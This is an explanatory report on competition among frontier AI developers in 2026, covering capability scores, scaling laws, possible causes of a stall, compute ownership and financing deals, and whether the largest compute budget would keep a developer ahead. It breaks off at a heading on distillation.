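# Competition among frontier AI developers, and who would lead if scaling stalled

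## What the developers compete for, and what a stall in scaling would be

A frontier AI developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. In late 2026 the clearest examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, also in the United States, are some way behind them, as are several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. All of these companies train large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text and other data and can then write, reason, produce code and operate other software. They also spend heavily on computing power, because models trained with more of it have so far been better.

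Scaling means making AI more capable by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Much of the industry's spending is a bet that scaling will keep working. If it stopped working, or if the companies could no longer afford it, their ranking and the care they take before releasing a model might change.

### What it means to lead

A company can lead in model quality, revenue, users or computing power without leading in the others. A developer can sign up hundreds of millions of people to a free product and earn little from each, while a rival with far fewer users sells expensive coding tools to businesses.

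A developer can also have a great deal of computing power without having the best model. In 2025 xAI owned Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, with over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Grok 3, the model xAI trained there, scored 139 on Epoch AI's index of general capability in April 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored about 145.

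That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Its scale is fixed by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Each was the best model available at its release, so the top score rose twenty points in a little under fourteen months. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 162.5 and OpenAI's 161.7. The best models of Moonshot, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta all scored between 155 and 157.5. The top scores have a margin of error of about three points either way, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between those two and the rest is probably real.

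Different developers lead on different benchmarks. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, shortly after Google released Gemini 4 Carbon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on a test of extended coding work and Carbon scored 61.2. On a test of business workflows, Carbon led with 53.9 percent and Fable 5.2 was second with 51.4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trailed Fable 5.2 on both tests, but the comparison left out a newer OpenAI model, which the company announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

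A lead can also be measured in time, as the number of months a follower takes to match the leader's earlier score. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

### Compute and the scaling law

Compute is the industry's word for computing power. It can be measured in chips, megawatts of electricity, or the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform (FLOP). Epoch AI calculates that a thousand H100 chips running for two months at 30 percent of full speed perform about 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took a number of operations of the same order of magnitude.

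Developers use compute to train new models, run experiments, and serve users. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test a method before using it in a large training run. Serving users takes chip time for every answer, and much more for "reasoning" models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so a company that wants a bigger training run without buying more hardware has to take capacity from its researchers or its customers.

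A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's error from the compute used to train it. Error is roughly how badly the model guesses the next piece of a text it has never seen. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, and that many developers and investors use it to guide their decisions.

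The law has diminishing returns built into it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining error:

| Total compute | Error | Compute added in this step | Error removed in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 10 | 80 | 9 | 20 |
| 100 | 64 | 90 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 51.2 | 900 | 12.8 |

The last step removes less than a hundredth as much error per unit of added compute as the first, even though the scaling law holds perfectly throughout. Progress at the frontier has still looked steady because developers have kept multiplying their compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, or one tenfold step roughly every seventeen months.

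Better algorithms and data add to this, and effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains from both. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, although the underlying data are consistent with anything from two to six times. If hardware grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. If hardware stopped growing, the efficiency gains would not stop immediately, but they might well slow down because researchers find them by running experiments that need chips.

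A stall, or plateau, is a lasting slowdown in the capability gained from scaling. It can happen because extra compute yields smaller gains, because compute itself stops growing, or because investors or customers stop paying. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose scenarios for 2030 Bengio and colleagues reproduce, lists all of these as possible causes of a halt, along with a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs. It compares a halt to the history of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The OECD considers a halt, slower progress, continued progress and acceleration all plausible, so its scenarios are more useful for sorting the causes than for choosing among the outcomes.

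### If extra compute buys less

Scaling laws describe past results and may not hold at sizes nobody has tried. The most concrete reason for doubt is the limited supply of data. Bengio and colleagues report that the public internet holds about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) of high-quality text, and developers already train on collections approaching that size. A larger model trained without new data gains less from its extra compute.

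The ways around a data shortage work unevenly. Video would supply 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens, but a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also write their own training material, which works better in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results and discard mistakes. Strategic planning and creative writing have no such check, so errors can build up from one generation of models to the next, which researchers call model collapse. Coding ability might therefore keep improving during a data shortage while other abilities level off.

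OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, and Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that more scaling may not bring proportionate economic value. But customers could already get a better model from OpenAI. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI when it came out in February 2025, two points above Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released ten weeks earlier, scored 142.7. The case is therefore fairly strong evidence against using more compute only to make models larger, but much weaker evidence against using more compute at all.

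The wider record follows the same pattern. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Someone who expects scaling to stall can argue that the older approach was yielding smaller gains and that progress recovered only because of a single invention, with no guarantee of another, while someone who expects progress to continue can answer that developers found a new use for compute when they needed one. Gains from reasoning could also slow. In the OECD's scenario of slower progress, reasoning systems generalise less well than their developers hoped.

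A stall of this sort would hurt the largest spenders most, at least in the contest for the best model. A company with ten times a rival's compute is one tenfold step ahead on the scaling law, and that step would improve its model less than before. This inference has a limit, because the company could still use the extra chips to run more experiments and serve more users.

### If compute stops growing

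In this kind of stall, the scaling law still holds, but companies cannot get the hardware they need. Epoch AI makes the most detailed case that this is coming. Its argument depends on lead time, the interval between planning a new model and putting it to use. Companies can rent small amounts of compute within hours or days, but larger amounts require new infrastructure, which takes longer to build as the amount grows.

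| What the developer must do | Compute investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

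Every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. The institute applied this to OpenAI, which it estimates had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

The one-year figure is approximate. In its closing caveat, Epoch AI gives eight months per tenfold step and allows that the true figure could be four. Build times also vary widely between projects. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's planned Hyperion cluster, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Companies can save time by applying for permits before funding is in place, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could presumably speed up construction further. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but it is less sure how large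 it will be.

Bengio and colleagues are less worried about physical limits, and conclude that neither chips nor power is likely to stop the growth of training runs before 2030, provided that investment continues. The largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts if power use keeps growing at its present rate, and American construction plans can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. Chip production could allow a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, while the current trend requires one 10,000 times the size.

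That proviso accounts for much of the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues ask what the industry could build if the money kept coming. Epoch AI asks how quickly investors will provide it when it takes longer to see whether each step paid off. A chip factory can be feasible and still open two years late because its backers waited to see what the last round of spending earned.

Outsiders might not notice such a slowdown at first. Lead times limit a company's total compute, but the company can keep enlarging its training runs for a while by giving them a larger share of that total. Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth in the size of training runs for another one to two years, or until 2026 or 2027, counting from its mid-2025 figures. In the meantime, this would leave less compute for researchers' experiments and for serving customers.

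A hardware shortage would tend to preserve the developers' current ranking. Those with chips installed, power under contract and data centres under construction would keep their advantage, and those still waiting for delivery could not catch up by spending more. Chip ownership is already concentrated. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any given time. Developers that rent chips would be more vulnerable than those that own them, particularly if they rent from a company that trains its own models.

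### If the money stops

Investors could stop funding further scaling even if the scaling law holds and chips are available. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to fund increases of about tenfold at a time, waiting to see the returns from each resulting product before deciding whether to fund the next. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sought $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

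Customers adopt AI more slowly than developers improve it. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely. Small and medium firms employ 60 percent of the world's workers and often lack the expertise or infrastructure to adopt these systems. Revenue can therefore fall short of a developer's spending plan even in a year when scores rise on every benchmark. Prices are also falling. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, and OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 as doing better work at lower cost. At lower prices, a developer has to sell more to justify the same data centre.

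The exposed companies in this case are those that depend on outside capital. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to pay for their training runs, and Anthropic was expecting to list its shares in November 2026, after which public investors would review its spending every quarter. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits, though their shareholders could still object.

### The trend in late 2026

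The main index, ECI, shows no stall. The best score rises by about 14 to 16 points a year, depending on the start and end points, and Epoch AI's fitted line gives 14. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by 12.5 points, a rate of about 15 a year. In the OECD's scenario of a halt, progress flattens after 2025, which did not happen in the first half of 2026.

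The summer was flatter. None of the models in the data released between Fable 5 and the end of August beat its score, and by then the record was about two and a half points below the trend line. That sounds like more than it is. The index went longer without a new record between December 2024 and March 2025, and the trend survived. Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5: GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 top the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

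In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. Growth in the time horizon, a measure of how long a task models can complete, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models, but the first of those models came out five months after the April date, so either the dating is imprecise or something else also contributed.

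There are two reasons to be careful with the index. First, it records models' scores but not the resources used to reach them, so it could keep rising at a steady rate while each point took more and more compute. Extra compute could already be yielding smaller gains, with larger budgets making up the difference. Second, benchmark points are an imperfect guide to useful work. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

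Evidence from inside a developer is scarce. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. By Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following twelve months, and saw a significant risk that progress would be faster still. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR also estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This is the most direct public look at the question by anyone outside a company, but it covers only one company. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

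Most forecasts of a slowdown are for after 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, expects slowing from 2027. The lead-time argument points to roughly the same period, when companies can no longer supply their training runs by taking computing capacity from other uses. On both views, the trend should still be healthy in 2026.

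## How developers compete on spending and compute

While scaling still works, the large developers compete for chips and electricity as well as customers. OpenAI is the only one that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. For the others, the best public figures are estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which draw on power disclosures, company accounts and analysis of individual data centres. Because developers use several kinds of chip, Epoch AI expresses each total as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

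The last column of the table below is less reliable than the others. The gigawatt figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from OpenAI's memo to its investors, which Kim describes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The figures for xAI come from IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* and cover all of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The figures for Google and Meta are the parent company's planned capital spending, converted from the Swedish kronor in Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*.

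| Developer | Compute used, December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents (estimate, 90% range) | Who owns it | Main chips | Capacity and growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Cloud companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Nvidia | 1.9 GW at end of 2025; plans 30 GW by 2030 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google | Google's own TPUs | Parent plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026 |
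| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google | Amazon Trainium, Google TPUs, Nvidia | 1.4 GW at end of 2025, 7–8 GW at end of 2027 (both OpenAI's estimates) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly Meta, with some rented | Nvidia | Parent plans to spend about $140 billion in 2026 |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX | Nvidia | 1.7 GW in September 2026; target of 2.5–3 GW by year end; at least 13 GW by end of 2027 (Musk's forecast) |

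The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Google as a whole had far more computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about five million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, but used much of this for cloud customers and for services outside its AI lab. SpaceX's gigawatts overstate the capacity available to xAI, because Anthropic rents some of it. Gigawatts also understate growth in computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power quadrupled.

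### Owning compute and renting it

Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips that their AI labs use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it can reach $50 billion. In return for this spending, the owner decides how to use the chips and cannot lose them to a higher bidder. Google also designs its own chips, the tensor processing units (TPUs), which the newspaper Mint considers a potentially large cost advantage over companies that rely on Nvidia.

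An AI lab inside a company that owns its chips has to compete for them with the company's other businesses. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates from mid-2025 split Meta's roughly equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose which posts and ads people see, though Meta has probably moved more chips to its AI lab since then. Such a company can therefore expand its lab's compute quickly without buying more chips, if it is willing to take them from a profitable business.

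Owning data centres is also becoming a strain for very rich companies. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend more than $720 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent about $9 billion more than it earned in cash.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. They rent it from cloud companies, which buy the chips and run the data centres. Renting spreads the cost over years and lets a young company use equipment it could not afford to buy. But the contracts are long and mostly binding, and many of the suppliers have other interests in the developer. The table shows Anthropic's largest contracts, with terms from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and the newer Google and Microsoft amounts from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft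 e Google*.

| Supplier | Amount and term | When Anthropic can leave | Supplier's other interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in rent, five-year leases | Only on default | Lends to Anthropic |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract | Investor and rival developer |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Owns the rival developer xAI |
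| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract | Investor |
| Microsoft | $47.2–49.2 billion, to 2033 | Only for breach or undelivered capacity | Investor |

The suppliers seem to have gained little formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, states that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its non-voting shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12 percent. Google has more influence over the money it provides, since it can make $30 billion of it depend on revenue targets.

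SpaceX could do Anthropic more immediate harm than any shareholder. It too can cancel their agreement on 90 days' notice, which would let Musk take chips back from a competitor of xAI. But SpaceX would lose a large share of its revenue, since one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of it in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic has tried to depend less on any one supplier by running its models on four makes of chip and using software to move work among them. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it has also begun to lease chips itself and install them in rented data centres, a step towards ownership.

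### A circular deal, step by step

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia, both major backers of OpenAI, made such a deal with Anthropic:

1. Microsoft and Nvidia pledged to invest $15 billion in Anthropic. The deal reportedly valued the company at about $350 billion, up from $183 billion in September.
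2. Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
3. Microsoft was to provide that capacity with Nvidia chips, so part of Anthropic's payments would pass through Microsoft to Nvidia.
4. Microsoft could then report more cloud revenue and Nvidia more chip sales, while both held shares that would gain value if Anthropic grew.

Critics of these deals worry that the sellers are partly funding their own sales, which makes demand look stronger than it is. OpenAI had already made larger deals of this kind. In September 2025 it agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By November OpenAI's commitments had reached $1.4 trillion, and Microsoft's shares fell 3 percent when it announced the Anthropic deal.

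In Anthropic's case the worry has so far proved exaggerated. The $15 billion could have covered at most half of the Azure bill. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the two investors pledged in total. Anthropic has also raised its Azure commitment by more than half since the original deal.

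Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, is more circular. Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent in exchange for notes that carry 9 percent interest. The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so the debt would grow by about half in five years.

Suppliers can also help finance compute by backing loans from other investors. In one case described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors led by the asset manager Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion lacks this protection and carries 8.5 percent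 interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute, while The Information calls capital the main bottleneck. Epoch AI has the stronger evidence for the near term, because lenders committed most of this money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. But they lent only about an eighth of it based on Anthropic's own credit and the value of the chips. The case therefore shows that developers can borrow on this scale while large suppliers are willing to back them, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if those suppliers lost confidence.

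### What share of the world's compute they use, and for what

The five developers in the first table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running. The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of those running. If chips take six months to install instead of three, about 12 million were running and the share rises to about half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), recommendation systems, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

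This lets the leaders grow faster than the supply of chips, but only for a few years. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled their total every year while the world's tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the whole industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, and Epoch AI already puts that spending near $1 trillion. A hardware-driven stall could therefore begin around the end of the decade even if every current construction project succeeds.

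Developers use compute to serve users and for research and development, which includes experiments and the final training runs that produce released models. OpenAI used more compute for development than for serving users in 2024, then divided it roughly equally in 2025. Most of its development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI finds the same pattern at other developers. Companies could therefore make their final runs considerably larger by shifting compute from experiments.

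Anthropic, by contrast, has reduced the share of its compute spending that goes to serving customers. That share was up to 44 percent in the first half of 2025. A year later it was at most 27 percent of a much larger total, $8.95 billion, while at least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Free public access accounted for the small remainder. The share fell partly because Anthropic's models became cheaper to run, and partly because the company had less capacity than its customers wanted, which limited how much it could spend on serving them.

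How a company divides its compute can matter as much as the total. If Anthropic had given two thirds of its compute to development at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had given half, they would have had about 790,000 and 870,000 H100 equivalents for that work. OpenAI would have led by about 10%, despite having almost 50% more compute in total. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies Anthropic's 2026 division to its 2025 capacity, but it shows why a company with many free users may have a smaller advantage in research than in total compute.

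### OpenAI's memo and what followed

In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that it had more compute than Anthropic and that its lead was widening. In a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", it compared its 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic. It expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027, and its own capacity to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI wrote that the gap mattered because "compute is now a product constraint".

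The memo was partly a reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, with their spending. According to Mint, OpenAI responded that Anthropic had underestimated demand, and cited an analyst's suggestion that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it was short of compute.

OpenAI's memo estimated that Anthropic had about 70 percent of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025. This estimate may have been too high, even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look small, because Anthropic's cloud computing bill was reportedly only a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's. The two percentages might differ because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI's figure is similar to OpenAI's, but it does not settle the matter because Epoch AI used the memo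 as one of its sources.

The criticism was fair at the time. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) describes stricter usage limits and frequent outages at Anthropic, which drove some business customers to competitors. But in the same week as the memo, OpenAI paused a data centre project in the United Kingdom because of energy costs and regulation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*.

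Anthropic then bought far more compute than the memo had anticipated. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, and later agreements raise this to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. By September it had signed contracts for at least 14.8 gigawatts over the coming years, according to a count by The Information that 龙 summarises in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. OpenAI still had the larger plan, with a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030, but in April it had identified only 8 gigawatts, and a source told Kim that another 14 were in sight.

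Anthropic has sharply narrowed its gap with OpenAI in compute spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the year. Anthropic's rate is about 80 percent of OpenAI's, up from just over 40 percent in 2025. Its capacity may have grown less than its spending suggests, because it has paid high prices for chips at short notice. But in May Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that both companies would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, well above OpenAI's estimate for Anthropic.

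Total commitments are a poor way to compare OpenAI and Anthropic because they cover different periods. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in commitments in November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), but these run until 2045, and only $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027.

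The evidence for OpenAI's claim that more compute would bring more sales is mixed. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI but sold more. By early September its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI in July. Anthropic's growth then slowed to about 45 percent in the third quarter, a third of the previous quarter's rate, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, while daily use of OpenAI's coding tool had risen tenfold since early August. Besides scarce compute, Anthropic faced other problems. Some large customers were moving staff to tools they had built themselves, and many companies were limiting what their engineers could spend on AI.

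### Why no developer stops buying

Developers have to order compute before they know how much they will need. Anthropic attributes its results in 2026 to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, when its revenue was a small fraction of what it became. An order placed today is based on a guess about demand in 2028, and a developer that guesses too low has few good ways to correct the mistake.

A developer can ration the compute it has. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes the usual methods, which include usage limits on monthly subscriptions and sending easy questions to smaller models. Customers notice when a developer rations too much, and they can switch to a rival fairly easily.

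A developer can also rent chips at short notice, at a higher price. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Even so, turning customers away would probably have cost it more than the chips did, because in the first half of the year it earned almost seven dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. That figure is an average, and the last customers to arrive may bring in less revenue per dollar spent, but the margin is wide enough that a shortage looks worse than some idle capacity.

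A late buyer cannot get a large data centre quickly. Uko reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that by September 2026 both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were behind schedule. Replacing one gigawatt would take between 33 and 50 such sites.

Rivals' orders make waiting even riskier because they draw on the same supply. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A developer that cut its orders alone would leave more chips for its competitors and might later lose customers to them for lack of chips. Each company can therefore have good reason to keep buying even if all would prefer to spend less.

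Buying too much compute is also dangerous. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters finding that Anthropic would owe about 80 percent of an earlier $518 billion in planned spending whether or not it used the capacity. Amodei has called compute Anthropic's biggest business dilemma and warned that the company could overstretch itself. So far, shortage has been the more pressing risk. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had.

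## The view that the largest compute budget would keep the lead

Developers are ordering chips now for 2028, and by then larger training runs may bring much smaller gains. On one view, the company with the most compute would still lead, because it would have the most to use on other ways of improving models. Rivals with a tenth as much could not make up the difference through efficiency. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes the fullest case for the importance of compute. It is about competition while scaling still works, so parts of its argument would change in a stall.

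### What compute buys besides larger models

Final training runs use only a small part of development compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024. If larger final runs were no longer worthwhile, most development compute would still be useful, although some experiments serve only to prepare the next large run and would no longer be needed.

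Developers also spend compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems, and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. Every attempt takes chip time, so a company with more chips can run more attempts on more kinds of task. The resulting reasoning models use further compute on each hard question. A company can also use chips that no longer improve a model to serve paying customers.

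In August 2026 OpenAI had to find other uses for some of its chips at short notice. Early tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so on 7 August the company restricted Astra to more secure research systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the compute going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the following week. Researchers evidently had other work waiting, because they switched to other models. Those models already had a larger share of the compute, so a 17.2 percent increase in their allocation offset about 85 percent of the fall. One week of data is too little to tell whether the new work was as valuable as the work it replaced, and a safety restriction on one model is a much smaller disruption than a general fall in the returns to training.

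Cunningham and colleagues use past results to put a rough value on a compute advantage: 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. A tenfold increase would add about 15 points, or roughly a year of progress at the frontier. By the same calculation, OpenAI's estimated advantage over Anthropic in total compute at the end of 2025 would be worth about 2.5 points, within the index's margin of error. A larger budget therefore better explains why a few rich developers stay ahead of everyone else than which of them comes first.

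### Closing a tenfold gap

A compute-poor developer has about a tenth as much compute as the largest developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Compute-poor developers can try to get more out of each chip, and Epoch AI judges methods of doing so by whether they help these developers much more than the largest ones.

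Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute and another has 10. If a new method makes both three times as efficient, their effective compute rises to 300 and 30, and the gap is still tenfold. If only the second developer can use the method, the gap falls to 3.3-fold, or 100 against 30. To close the gap, the second developer would need a tenfold gain that its rival did not share.

Epoch AI considers three ways developers with less compute could get such a gain: making discoveries faster than rivals with more compute, copying those rivals' discoveries, and training on their models' outputs. It doubts that developers with less compute make discoveries faster, partly because testing ideas takes compute.

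Some discoveries widen the gap even when both sides know about them, because they save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, is one example. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that better algorithms made the first stage of training 2.5 times more efficient each year at the frontier, but only 1.5 times at small scale.

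### Copying methods

Copying spares a follower much of the research needed to find out what works. Researchers talk to one another and change employers, and outsiders can reconstruct a method from a company's published work. Simply knowing that something is possible may also help. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Its program scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2, and took roughly half the compute to train.

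Reasoning models spread quickly too, with several developers releasing their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about a tenth as much compute as o1, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative.

Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying can overcome a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a rival's model perfectly on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, during which the rival would keep improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not freed them from the cost of research. Rich developers copy too. They read academic papers, hire researchers from universities and smaller companies, and can study open-weight models in detail.

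In a stall, the three-month delay would matter less because the leader would improve less while the follower was training. Leaders can also copy only what others publish or let slip. Chinese companies have released many models openly, but Alibaba keeps its best ones closed. A developer with little compute that made a large discovery during a stall would have good reason to keep it secret, and the leaders' larger budgets would then help them only if they could make the same discovery themselves.

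SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks copying is more powerful. It finds that open models have matched the first closed model of each generation in half the time it took in the previous generation. This is good evidence that followers are learning new methods faster. But by the time they match that first model, its developer may have released a better one, so the result does not show that they are catching up with the leader.

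### Distillation

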